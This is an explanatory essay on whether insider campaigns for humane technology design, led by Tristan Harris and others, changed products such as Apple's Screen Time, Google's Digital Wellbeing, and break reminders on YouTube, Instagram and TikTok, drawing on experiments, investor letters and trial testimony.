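# Did Insider Campaigns for Ethical Technology Design Change What Companies Do?

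## What the campaigners asked for, and how to judge whether they got it

Since 2013, people who helped build the products of Google, Facebook and other technology companies have campaigned to change how those products compete for attention. They argue that phones, feeds and video apps exploit known weaknesses in human psychology, and that designers could build them differently. Such a campaign is an insider campaign if current or former employees lead it, whether in public or within a company. The best-known one began in 2013, when Tristan Harris, a designer at Google, showed colleagues a set of slides. It gave the industry the slogan "Time Well Spent" and led in 2018 to a nonprofit, the Center for Humane Technology.

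Products changed in the years that followed. In 2018 Apple and Google added tools for tracking and limiting screen time to their phones, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, adopted the phrase "time well spent" as a company goal. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a lawsuit over social media harms. *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the company also accepted a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18.

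People disagree about how much credit the campaigners deserve for this. Deutsche Telekom's speaker biography of Harris lists Zuckerberg's goal and the Apple and Google features as results of Time Well Spent. The Center's staff write in *How Change Happens* that its podcast has "spurred more ethical tech development practices", though they name no company or practice. An early Quartz article, *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* (2018), took the opposing view that companies had turned the slogan into marketing, made a few cosmetic changes and kept the advertising business that caused the trouble.

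Harris is closer to the critics than his biography suggests. He told Business Insider that the features for setting limits on phones and apps were misguided. The Center for Humane Technology's *Social Media in Society* lists its successes on social media as a documentary, testimony to Congress and 42 lawsuits by state attorneys general, but no product changes. In spring 2026 the Center's co-founder Aza Raskin said in its *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal* that court orders against Meta might "for the first time" bring product changes able to affect engagement, which is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, visits, clicks, likes, comments and shares. Raskin had reason to play up the court orders, having just testified in one of the trials. Taken at face value, though, his remark means that nothing the companies had done since 2013 had affected engagement, which was what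 the campaign was about.

### From a slide deck to a nonprofit

Harris had studied at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, which taught students how software can influence behaviour. He came to Google when it bought his company in 2011, and worked on an email app there. He told PBS News Hour in January 2017 that nobody on the Gmail team set out to addict people to email. But the team did discuss whether a phone should buzz for every message, and that one choice could interrupt a billion people at dinner.

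His slides, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", went viral inside Google. The psychologist Paul Marsden later published the text as *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*. Harris built his case on five weaknesses:

- People misjudge how long a tap will take them. An alert about a tagged photo is in effect an invitation to spend twenty minutes on Facebook.
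- Unpredictable rewards are the hardest to give up, which is why slot machines make so much money for casinos.
- Fear of missing something important keeps people checking.
- People choose worse when nothing makes them pause.
- They also choose worse under stress, which email itself can bring on.

More than 1,500 employees had joined an internal group on the subject by the time of the transcript. Harris still came to think he had failed inside the company. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he left in 2016 to work full-time on Time Well Spent, which was meant to push companies through public advocacy, design standards, design education and policy proposals. Other insiders were speaking up by then. Morris (2017) named Justin Rosenstein, a co-creator of Facebook's "like" button, and his former colleague Leah Pearlman.

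Harris, Raskin and Randima Fernando founded the Center for Humane Technology in 2018, according to the organisation's *Impact and Story*. Raskin describes himself as the inventor of infinite scroll. When Meta's lawyer suggested in court in 2026 that someone else had published the idea a couple of months earlier, Raskin replied that this relieved some of his guilt. In February 2018 the Center joined the children's advocacy group Common Sense in a campaign called Truth About Tech, with the former Facebook investor Roger McNamee among its leaders. The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* brought the argument to a mass audience in 2020, and the Center has since extended it to AI.

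### How attention becomes revenue

Harris gives an economic explanation for why products hold attention. A company that lives on advertising gives its product away and charges advertisers to appear in front of users. If a feed shows one advertisement a minute, someone who scrolls for 30 minutes sees 30. A redesign that keeps the same person for 33 minutes gives the company three more to sell at almost no extra cost. Across a billion users, small design choices are worth a great deal of money.

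Four pieces of design recur in the campaign's complaints:

- A push notification is a message that an app sends to a phone's screen, often with a buzz, while the person is doing something else.
- Infinite scroll loads new posts as the user nears the bottom of a page, so the page never ends. Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019 that this takes away "stopping cues", the small breaks at which people decide whether to go on.
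- Autoplay starts a video without a click.
- A default is the setting a user gets without choosing anything. It decides whether the other three are switched on for the many people who never open the settings menu.

Competition makes all this harder to undo. In a 2017 TED talk, transcribed on Amara, Harris described a company that sees a competitor taking its market share and responds by autoplaying every video in its newsfeed. He had made the general point in the 2013 slides that successful products compete by exploiting psychological weaknesses, so a company that stops on its own falls behind. If that is right, companies acting voluntarily will tend to pick changes that reduce engagement only slightly. We can test this prediction against what companies have done since 2018.

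Revenue is less closely tied to time spent than Harris sometimes suggests, however. It also depends on how many people use the product, how many advertisements they see and what advertisers pay for each. A company can therefore let time spent fall without losing income, so a fall does not prove that it has changed its goals. Companies that do not rely on advertising can also benefit from engagement. One of Harris's favourite examples is Netflix, whose chief executive counted sleep among its competitors, and which relied on subscriptions when Harris began citing it.

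### The demands

The campaign never issued one fixed list. The slides, interviews and testimony do contain some fairly concrete requests, though, and they come down to these:

- Fewer and better-timed notifications. The slides ask Google to hold messages back unless they are important and to gather them into digests by default. In 2018 Harris was asking how to persuade Apple to design a phone that interrupts people less often, as Fortune (2018) reported.
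- Stopping points and a little friction. Harris pointed to Google's own kitchens, which kept unhealthy snacks available but put them in jars, slightly out of sight. He wanted software to leave room for the same pause. By 2026 he was asking for autoplay to be off unless the user turns it on.
- A different measure of success. Harris told PBS News Hour that companies should maximise "net positive improvements to people's lives" instead of engagement and time. He also wanted a "Hippocratic oath" for software designers, along with new ratings and certification standards, according to the Atlantic profile that e-flux quotes.
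- A different business model. Free is "the most expensive business model we've ever created", Harris told KQED, and he suggested that paying subscribers might lead companies to compete for something other than attention. In the material he gave the Senate, the Center went further and called for a ban on advertising models that exploit an intimate knowledge of the user.

The campaigners also asked for regulation. In *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology* (2018), Common Sense Media promised ethical design standards for the industry and "an aggressive policy agenda" against manipulative practices.

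Harris changed his mind about Google's incentives between the slides and the Senate testimony. In 2013 he told colleagues that Google had "fortunate incentives", because its main business was answering searches and letting people get on with their lives. He thought change could only come from the top of large companies, and that Google was well placed to lead it. Six years later he told senators that he had failed at Google because companies lack the right incentive to change, and he used YouTube, which Google owns, as a leading example of the harm.

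The campaign therefore left two standards for judging its success, and much of the disagreement comes from people using different ones. A company could grant everything in the 2013 slides (digests, quieter phones, a design-ethics team) and still refuse everything Harris was asking for by 2019. The critics in Quartz judged Facebook's new tools against the business model and found them trivial, though someone who had read only the slides might have called them a decent start. It seems fairest to judge each change by the specific demand it was supposed to meet, and then to ask separately whether it affected the incentives.

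### Four questions

Judging a campaign's success means asking what changed in the product, whether the campaign caused the change, what effect anyone measured, and whether the change lasted. A company's announcement usually covers only the first question, and often not very well, because the company can describe a feature everyone gets by default in the same terms as one buried three menus deep.

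Cause is the hardest to establish. A change that follows a campaign is weak evidence that the campaign caused it, because companies also answer to legislators, investors, advertisers, journalists and competitors. When Apple and Google brought out their tools, Michael Priem, who runs a marketing firm, asked in MarTech's *Marketers say Time Well Spent movement isn't influencing social media plans* whether the companies were being altruistic or giving way to pressure. The companies' own accounts don't settle the question. When Meta agreed to the 2026 settlement, it described the changes as part of its "longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens", but The Nation (2026) pointed out that the company had tried at least six times in three years to have the case thrown out.

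Campaigners have the opposite temptation, to take credit for whatever happens. Better evidence would be an internal document or sworn testimony in which decision-makers explain their reasons. A change that matches an unusual detail of the campaign's requests would also be some evidence, and stronger evidence than a change any regulator or worried parent might have suggested.

Harris himself told the Senate Commerce Committee that only outside pressure, from policymakers, shareholders, the media and advertisers, had ever changed what companies do. On that view, an insider campaign works indirectly, by giving those outsiders arguments, witnesses and evidence. The Center uses similar reasoning when it counts the attorneys general's lawsuits among its successes. This is a reasonable way to think about influence, but it means the Center must share the credit with prosecutors who had their own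 investigators and legal powers, and it makes the Center's claim of influence harder to refute.

Measuring effects requires usage data, which the companies hold and seldom publish, so outsiders often have only thin evidence. MarTech found that just 18% of marketers said Time Well Spent had influenced their social media strategy, and the head of social strategy at the advertising agency Wieden + Kennedy had not seen much of a shift in engagement. These are the impressions of people who buy advertisements, who would miss a modest fall in use. Comparing people who switch on a time limit with people who don't is also misleading, because the first group was probably already trying to cut down. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that give a change to randomly chosen users and not to the rest. Large estimates not based on an experiment deserve suspicion, including Harris's guess in 2026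 that making autoplay opt-in on every app would shrink what he called the "brainrot economy" by at least half overnight.

Whether a change lasts depends partly on who can undo it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law or court enforces, so a company can drop it in the next software update, while a court order binds the company until the order expires.

A company may change its product after a campaign even though the campaign didn't cause the change, the change barely affects users, and it doesn't last. Suppose users of a video app watch for an average of 60 minutes a day, and the company adds a bedtime reminder that they can switch on in the settings. Two percent of users do, and they watch five minutes less a day, which lowers the average across all users by six seconds. Campaigners take credit for the reminder, but they had asked for autoplay to stop at ten in the evening.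 The company had written the code for the reminder a year earlier, when a government proposed to require such reminders. Eighteen months after the announcement, a redesign removes the setting.

The reminder in that story is a cosmetic change, meaning one that improves the company's image but leaves users' behaviour and the company's product goals about as they were. A substantive change is a lasting change to defaults, ranking (the order in which a feed shows its items) or product goals that measurably affects what users see or do. Neither definition depends on whether campaigners caused the change.

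A substantive change can still do harm, and a cosmetic tool may be welcome to the few people who use it. Raskin has suggested that courts punish Meta by making its pages load 100 to 200 milliseconds more slowly, a delay too short for most people to notice. He expects this to cut use significantly, and cites an Amazon finding that each extra 100 milliseconds reduced its revenue by 1%. If he is right, the delay would be about as substantive as a design change can be. But it would slow pages equally for a teenager who can't stop scrolling and someone trying to reach a support group, and people might spend the hours they gave up on Instagram in another app.

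## Screen-time tools built into phones

Deutsche Telekom's biography of Harris credits him with the screen-time features on Apple and Google phones. These features are a good first case because both companies described them in some detail and researchers have since run experiments on tools much like them.

Google announced Digital Wellbeing, a package of tools for the next release of Android, at its developer conference in May 2018. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O ‘18* (2018) lists a dashboard of phone use and a timer for individual apps among the tools. Less than a month later, Apple announced Screen Time for the iPhone and iPad in *iOS 12 introduces new features to reduce interruptions and manage Screen Time* (2018). It released the feature that autumn.

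### How the tools work

Both products include a usage report. Apple's shows how long a person spends in each app, how many notifications arrive and how often they pick up the phone. Google's dashboard counts unlocks instead of pickups. Both also let the user set a daily time limit for an app or, on Apple's devices, a whole category of apps. The phone warns the user shortly before the time runs out and then blocks the app.

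Apple's Downtime blocks apps during scheduled hours, such as bedtime, and hides their notifications. Apple presented it mainly as a tool for parents, who can choose to keep apps like Phone or Books available. Google's nearest equivalent was Wind Down, a bedtime mode meant to remind people to stop scrolling and go to sleep.

Adults have to switch the limits on themselves, and can then ignore them. When time runs out on an iPhone, the user can tap a button marked "Ignore Limit", which Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) use in *SwitchTube* as their example of weak enforcement. Google acknowledged the loophole in *Technology for today's world*, saying that people who reached their limit would not be able to use the app any more "(unless you cheat!)". To get past the limit on Android today, a person has to open the settings and delete the timer, according to Google's *Manage how you spend time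 on your Android phone with Digital Wellbeing*. That takes longer than tapping a button, but it needs nobody's permission. A limit that the user can dismiss or extend is a soft limit. Limits for children are firmer, since a parent can set them from another device and the child has to ask for more time.

### What Harris had wanted instead

Harris had mostly wanted fewer interruptions, and neither usage reports nor app timers were among his main requests. Apple's changes to notifications came closer to what he wanted than Screen Time did. The new software grouped notifications, let people send an app's alerts quietly to a list, and had Siri, Apple's assistant, suggest which alerts to silence based on the ones they acted on.

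Google, Harris's former employer, went further on YouTube by letting people bundle their notifications into one daily digest and choose when it arrived. Digests were one of the more specific ideas in Harris's 2013 slides, but he had asked for them to be the default, and YouTube made them optional.

In a 2019 interview with Wolverton, published in *One of the tech industry's leading critics*, Harris applauded the companies' direction but thought they had misdiagnosed the problem. They seemed to believe that people who saw their usage data would "magically start to operate differently". He also thought limits were inadequate, because someone who reaches for the phone twice in a minute out of anxiety or a craving for novelty needs more than a message telling them not to.

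He wanted designers to steer people towards activities that restore them and connect them with others. That is rather vague, but he also suggested a concrete design in which a feed starts to slow down at an unpredictable point, so that scrolling becomes frustrating and the person gives up. He expected this to work better than a reminder that an hour and 23 minutes had gone by.

Other critics were harsher. Arielle Pardes of Wired complained in 2018 that nothing else about the phones had changed and that "you still have to dodge the constant notifications" (quoted in *Time Well Spent*, Jorge, Amaral and de Matos Alves, 2022). Pardes also pointed out that Apple had launched Memoji, a personalised emoji, in the same software, giving people another reason to look at the screen. Jorge and colleagues examined seven screen-time tools from Apple, Google, Microsoft and the social media companies, and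 found that they offer only "simple, familiar, and limited possibilities of disconnecting".

### Who moved Apple and Google

On paper, two investors have a better claim to Screen Time than Harris does. On 6 January 2018 the hedge fund Jana Partners and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, wrote an open letter to Apple's board. They held about $2 billion of Apple shares between them. Sheehan (2018), in *Letter from JANA Partners & CalSTRS to Apple, Inc*, gives the full text, which contains five requests:

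- a committee of experts, including specialists in child development
- help for outside researchers, including access to Apple's data
- new tools and options for parents
- an explanation to parents of why Apple was offering them
- a senior executive in charge of the issue, with annual progress reports

Under new tools, the investors suggested limits on screen time, restricted hours and parental monitoring. Five months later Screen Time gave parents all three. On the day of Apple's announcement the investors published a second letter, Rosenstein, Mastagni and colleagues (2018), in *NEW Letter from JANA Partners and CALSTRS to APPLE INC*, which praised Apple for taking "a huge step" towards meeting their challenge. (Barry Rosenstein of Jana is a different person from Justin Rosenstein, formerly of Facebook.)

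The dates are consistent with the investors' first letter having influenced Apple, but also with other explanations. Two days after the letter, Apple said it already had new features in the works, according to Fortune's *Apple Says It Looks Out for Kids* (2018). The investors had given Apple only a courtesy call before going public, a person familiar with the matter told Business Insider's *Apple didn't know that activist investors wanted it to take on child safety*. So if Apple was telling the truth, some of the work began before it heard from them. The investors themselves wrote that Apple "may already have started work". But a company under criticism might well claim to have improvements planned, and Apple didn't name the features or say how far along they were. The letter may still have sped up the work or led Apple to focus more on parents. In their second letter, Jana and CalSTRS mention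 "our interaction with Apple", so the two sides were in contact at some point, but the investors don't say what they discussed.

Jana also picked a target that was likely to agree. One observer told TheStreet (2018) that Apple was "an easy win". Jana's spokesperson pointed out that Apple's business does not depend on overuse in the way that Facebook's or Twitter's arguably does, and Business Insider reported that annoyance with Facebook had prompted the campaign. Jana also had reason to want a visible success, because its assets had fallen by more than half since 2015 and it hoped to show prospective investors that it could do a new kind of activism. A company's agreement is weak evidence of a campaigner's influence if the campaigner chose the company because it would probably agree.

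Competition may also have led Apple to build Screen Time. Consumer Reports noted that Google's Family Link app had given Android users similar parental controls for nearly a year. 9to5Mac (2018) wrote that Google's dashboard announcement put more pressure on Apple. Apple is unlikely to have built Screen Time in the four weeks between the two announcements, but it had much longer to respond to Family Link.

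The investor letter does little to explain Google's tools. Later in 2018 Google said that its teams had worked on these features over the past year, so the work probably began in 2017, after Harris had left the company and before anyone wrote to Apple. Google credited its own research into phone habits. Harris is a more plausible influence at Google than at Apple because his slides had spread widely among Google's staff, but the published case for a link is mostly inference. An essay in Real Life says that the new tools "seem to have been inspired" by Time Well Spent, and nobody has produced a memo or a witness to confirm this.

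The Apple case has one documented link to insiders. To support their claim that companies design apps to be addictive, the investors cited public statements by former Facebook executives, including Sean Parker, its first president. They also noted that the original designers of the iPhone's interface, and Apple's own chief design officer, had worried publicly about overuse. They did not name Harris. Insiders thus gave the investors part of their argument, as Harris thought insiders should, but there is no documentation of whether that argument influenced Apple. Most likely, both companies already had work under way for several reasons, and public criticism made it more attractive to finish the work and announce it prominently.

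### Whether limits reduce use

The best evidence comes from an experiment that used Phone Dashboard, an Android app made for the study, rather than either company's tool. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads in 2020. All of them installed Phone Dashboard, which recorded which app was on the screen every five seconds. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits. The researchers tracked time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which totaled 153 minutes a day at the start.

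Over 12 weeks, people with access to limits spent 22 minutes, or 16%, less per day on these apps than people without. That average includes those who never used the feature. The effect declined only slightly over time, so novelty is an unlikely explanation. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set ones tight enough to restrict their use and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

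Harris was therefore too dismissive of limits in general. Limits may do nothing about the craving, but they reduced use by about a sixth. The other benefits look small. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that people with limits showed fewer signs of addiction, such as staying on the phone longer than they intended. Their overall well-being rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change.

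The 22 minutes probably overstate what Screen Time or Digital Wellbeing achieves. Most of the limits in the experiment were harder to escape. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. When their time ran out, a fifth of participants could extend it at once, as on an iPhone, a fifth could not extend it at all, and the rest had to wait two, five or 20 minutes. Allcott and colleagues think even a short wait can help, because the temptation may pass before the app reopens. The published average pools all these versions, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be with an "Ignore Limit" button. The surveys also walked participants through choosing an ideal amount of time and then encouraged them to enter it as a limit. The researchers expect that the feature would have done less without this help.

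An earlier, smaller experiment by Hoong (2021) did study the iPhone's own limits. Allcott and colleagues credit Hoong with pioneering the method of encouraging people to adopt such tools. Hoong found evidence that the limits can reduce time in the apps they cover, according to *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (Eddington, Poulsen and colleagues, 2026). So even soft limits seem able to work, at least for people encouraged to use them.

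Allcott and colleagues write that people rarely use the limits on their phones and apps, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. Neither Apple nor Google seems to publish the share of owners who set one. Before the experiment, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in limits, and 34% were not interested at all. Yet 89% of those with access used the feature once the survey had guided them through setup, so lack of interest can't be the whole explanation for low use. The setup screen seems at least as important as the strictness of the limit. In January 2018, Jana and CalSTRS proposed that Apple let parents enter a child's age during setup and get suitable options at that point. A default limit, like the one Meta accepted for teenagers in 2026, goes further because it reaches people who never open the menu.

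Figures on how often people keep to their limits differ widely. Google said in *Find your balance with new Digital Wellbeing tools* (2019) that app timers had helped people stick to their goals more than 90% of the time. *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on 42 digital wellbeing apps by Monge Roffarello and De Russis, who found that users kept to only 2% of timers.

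Google's figure deserves little weight because the company did not explain what counted as sticking to a goal. Someone who sets a two-hour limit on an app they use for 40 minutes will keep to it without trying, and someone who deletes the timer may not be counted. Google also reported that people who used Wind Down spent 27% less time on their phones at night, but many of them had presumably decided to go to bed earlier anyway. The 2% figure is also limited because it doesn't come from Apple's or Google's records. Neither number measures how often iPhone owners tap "Ignore Limit".

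Low take-up alone could explain why a tool that helps volunteers barely changes average use. If the people in the experiment who ignored the feature saved no time, those who used it saved about 25 minutes a day each. If one phone owner in 20 set a limit and half of them soon started to override it, average use across all owners would fall by about 37 seconds a day, even if everyone who kept to a limit saved the full 25 minutes. Volunteers are also unusually likely to benefit, and Allcott and colleagues found that limits helped most among people who had wanted to cut down. A year after the launch, Molla wrote in *Tech companies tried to help us spend less time on our phones* that the effort "didn't work". That is probably right about average use but too harsh about the minority who wanted a limit and kept to it.

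Stricter limits would not be a simple fix. A meta-analysis by Monge Roffarello and De Russis found that self-control tools have a small to medium effect on time spent. Lukoff and colleagues note in a review of earlier work that stricter tools generally cut use more but also frustrate people into abandoning them. Apple can therefore reasonably defend its override button. It had less advertising revenue to lose than Facebook did, so it may have chosen a soft limit mostly to avoid annoying its customers.

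Some people also want to change what they watch, which a timer cannot do for them. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that about half were trying to change how they used YouTube or planned to within a month. About a third of the goals people gave were about watching less, while around half were about watching different things, such as more educational videos and fewer comedy ones.

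### Usage reports and quieter phones

Harris's doubts about usage reports have held up better than his doubts about limits. Bhat and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that dashboards and pop-up reminders made people more aware of their screen time but didn't make them feel more in control of it. Bhat and colleagues got a slightly more hopeful result when they asked 25 students to guess their phone use each day and compare the guess with the phone's record. The students tended to underestimate their time on social media, and their positive mood improved by 10% over two weeks. But the study was tiny and had no comparison group, and Apple and Google don't ask users to do this daily exercise.

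Google's designers grew sceptical too. In Google's *Designing for Digital Wellbeing*, the interaction designer Sara Lunder recalls that screen-time totals left people feeling ashamed and annoyed during the pandemic, when they were using their phones to keep in touch with family and friends. Her team turned to "improved defaults", which take the burden off the individual. Harris had made a similar argument to his colleagues in 2013. Lunder was also admitting that the screen-time report at the centre of the 2018 launch had been a poor measure of well-being.

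Some direct evidence supports the quieter phones Harris originally asked for. In 2025, Eddington and colleagues followed 22 students through eight programming assignments and asked them to silence their phones for about half of the assignments, chosen at random. The students took fewer breaks of five minutes or more when their phones were silenced. Most benefited, but a few did worse, and hardly anyone was unaffected. Earlier studies they cite suggest that some people who mute their notifications worry about missing something and check the phone more, which may explain the worse results. Making silence the default, as Harris wanted, would probably help more people than it hurt, although 22 students on one course is a small sample.

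### Rival apps and unreliable limits

Apple also controlled which other tools iPhone owners could get. Jorge and colleagues, citing Pardes's reporting, note that makers of competing apps complained in 2018 that Apple was pushing them out of the App Store. In April 2019 the New York Times reported that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps over the previous year.

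Apple replied that several of the apps had put children's privacy and security at risk. These apps used mobile device management, a technology companies use to control employees' phones, which could give an app's maker access to a child's location, email accounts and browsing history. The risk was real, but in June 2019 Apple changed its rules to let parental-control apps use the technology under strict conditions, which suggests that it could have dealt with the problem without removing the apps.

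Apple's restrictions went beyond removing apps. Allcott and colleagues had to run their 2020 experiment on Android alone because outside developers could not build an equivalent limit for the iPhone. iPhone owners who wanted a firmer limit than one with an "Ignore Limit" button therefore had few alternatives. Apple opened parts of Screen Time to other developers in 2021, and apps such as One Sec now add a short pause before the user can open an app.

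Screen Time has also failed as a parental control, the one use in which its limits were not easy to dismiss. In July 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Downtime schedules parents set for their children kept reverting to earlier settings. Apple acknowledged the bug, which an earlier software update had not completely fixed.

Both companies have kept their tools. In September 2026 Google was working on a new design and on timers that apply one limit to several apps, according to Android Authority's *Digital Wellbeing could get multi-app timers, a new dashboard, Bedtime mode tweaks* (2026). Adults who want a limit still have to set one in the settings.

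## Break reminders and time limits inside the apps

YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok have all added break reminders or time limits since 2018. These companies depend on advertising far more than Apple does, so they had more reason to choose weak time limits. Lawsuits have made public some of the companies' own figures on these tools, but similar figures for Apple's Screen Time are still not available.

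### From optional reminders to Teen Accounts

In 2018, YouTube began offering a reminder to "take a break" after a chosen amount of viewing, according to Tubefilter (2025). By 2020 it had sent more than three billion reminders and added one for bedtime, according to Fast Company Middle East. The number of reminders sent doesn't measure how many people stopped watching. In 2023 YouTube turned both reminders on by default for American users under 18. Google's *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube* describes them as filling the whole screen. In October 2025 YouTube added a timer for Shorts, its feed of brief videos, but viewers can dismiss the notice and keep watching.

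Facebook and Instagram introduced an activity dashboard in August 2018, with an optional daily reminder and a new way to limit notifications. Tennessee later alleged in a lawsuit that Meta had promoted its "Time Spent" tools despite knowing of inaccuracies in them.

Instagram's Take a Break followed in December 2021. Users who switched it on got a prompt to pause for ten minutes once a session passed a set length. The prompt suggested other things to do, such as taking a few deep breaths or listening to a favourite song. MediaPost called these suggestions a delusional answer to compulsive use. TikTok went further with teenagers, prompting them after 60 minutes of use a day unless they changed the setting.

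In September 2024 Meta announced Instagram Teen Accounts and said it would move all teenagers into them automatically. The accounts are private, so a teenager has to approve each new follower. They come with Instagram's strictest message settings, a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes of use each day, and a sleep mode that mutes notifications from 10 pm to 7 am. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of these settings.

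Companies were still using versions of Harris's slogan. Meta said that Teen Accounts addressed parents' worry about whether their teenagers' time was "being well spent", and YouTube's head of Europe, the Middle East and Africa used almost the same words about its reminders.

*Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) examines 352 press releases and safety posts that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat together published between 2019 and 2024, an average of more than one a week.

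### TikTok's minute and a half

TikTok measured the effect of its prompt but did not intend the public to see the result. Kentucky sued the company in 2024 and quoted its internal documents in the complaint. A Kentucky public radio reporter could read the confidential passages because the redactions were faulty, and described the documents in an interview with Louisville Public Media (2024). NPR reported the contents that October.

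In TikTok's experiment, teenagers' average time on the app fell from about 108.5 minutes a day before the prompt to about 107 minutes with it, a drop of 1.4%, according to *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), an NPR story carried by OPB. The prompt appeared after 60 minutes, so average use was still 47 minutes above that threshold.

The fall was less than a tenth of the 16% fall that Allcott and colleagues measured among adults, most of whom could not immediately override their limits. TikTok turned the prompt on by default, so low take-up is unlikely to explain the difference. It seems more likely that teenagers saw the prompt and kept watching.

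TikTok had not set out to reduce use by much. According to the complaint, as described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the company judged the tool by three measures. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none of the three was less screen time. The company also planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. A 10% fall would have been about 11 minutes a day, seven times the fall TikTok found.

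The 10% threshold may have an innocent explanation, since any company might want to review a feature with an unexpectedly large effect, and a review need not end in a weaker tool. But Kentucky's lawyers say that TikTok did not try to improve the prompt after finding that it barely worked, even though a large fall in use would have prompted a review.

TikTok told NPR that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. It also cited its default screen-time limits as one of the safety features it had introduced voluntarily, but it did not dispute the figure of a minute and a half in either response.

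The documents are also rare evidence of TikTok's motive. If TikTok judged the tool by press coverage, then public criticism, to which insiders such as Harris had contributed, probably helped persuade the company to introduce it. But TikTok could satisfy its critics without teenagers spending noticeably less time on the app. On this evidence, the prompt was a cosmetic change, even though it was on by default.

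### Why so few teenagers took a break

Meta's usage figures became public in August 2026, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the company to trial in Oakland. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that an internal document showed only 1.8% of teenagers used Take a Break at one point. Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, reached 8.7%, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

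George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, gave the jury a much lower figure for Take a Break. According to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, his team found that below 0.165% of teenagers both enabled the reminder and acted on it. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* gives 0.165% as the share who enabled it. The first version is easier to reconcile with the 1.8%. If both figures describe roughly the same period, about one in 11 of the teenagers who used the reminder took the break.

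Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in a blog post the day before he testified to Congress in December 2021 that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. This was true, but he did not say how few had set them. At an adoption rate of 1.8%, 18 students in a school with 1,000 Instagram users would set the reminder, and 16 or 17 of them would keep it on. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed the adoption rate.

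Volichenko's team had argued for turning Take a Break on by default for younger teenagers. He testified that leadership refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). Those metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products. He said the refusal came about because staff feared that a default safety feature would cause large declines in these metrics, which several levels of managers would then have to explain to their superiors. Leadership also refused to turn Quiet Mode on by default for younger teenagers.

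This is what we would expect from Harris's argument about incentives. Meta was willing to offer a tool that hardly anyone used, but employees could not get approval for the version that might have reduced engagement. Volichenko was only one former employee, and he testified for the states, though under subpoena and unpaid. Other testimony supports part of his account. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, acknowledged that the company knew fewer people would use Take a Break if it was not on by default, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

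Meta had some reasonable replies. Its lawyer pointed out that even two in 1,000 teenage users came to hundreds of thousands of people, and Volichenko agreed. The lawyer also established that the reminder would never reach a teenager who opened Instagram constantly for short visits. When the lawyer asked whether Meta's communication about the tool had been a sham, Volichenko said it was accurate and that the team had reached its goal, though he considered the goal too modest.

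Mosseri's explanation was that "most teens didn't want it". Some surely didn't, but low use of an optional setting is poor evidence that most didn't. Allcott and colleagues found that adults who show little interest in limits may still use them once someone walks them through the setup. Teenagers may be less keen, but Instagram could have found out by asking each of them to choose.

Parents did not make up the difference. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. No court record confirms that figure, and Mosseri could not recall at the trial whether Meta had ever disclosed the share. Meta said in 2026 that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year (Mathur, 2026, *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens’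 Instagram algorithms*), but if the share was small to begin with, most teenagers could still be unsupervised.

More parental supervision might not help much. Project MYST, an internal Meta study with the University of Chicago, found that parental supervision and controls such as time limits had little effect on children's social media use. The finding emerged at an earlier trial in Los Angeles, according to The American Bazaar. The study may understate the effect of controls if parents tend to impose them on the children who already use social media most.

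### Testing the tools with invented teenagers

Meta holds the usage data, but anyone can open an account and test whether a tool works. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who later testified against the company, ran such tests in March 2025. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him on a second round of tests that June and July. They published the results with three child-safety groups in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

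The testers began with 53 entries on Meta's list of Instagram safety tools and tested 47. They set up accounts for invented teenagers, for supervising parents and for strangers trying to make contact. They left the teenagers' accounts on the default settings and tested them when new and again after two weeks. They rated a tool red if it had disappeared or a user could get round it, even by accident, in less than three minutes. They rated it yellow if it worked but had serious limitations, and green if it worked as described.

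The testers rated 30 tools red, nine yellow and eight green. Five of the seven tools for time spent and compulsive use were red. The testers never saw prompts to leave the app late at night or suggestions to switch topic after a long spell on one subject. They could not trigger Take a Break or the promised notices recommending it, and they could not find Take a Break in the settings. The 2018 dashboard and Quiet Mode worked, but a teenager who wanted notifications only for messages from friends had to go through 50 switches on ten screens.

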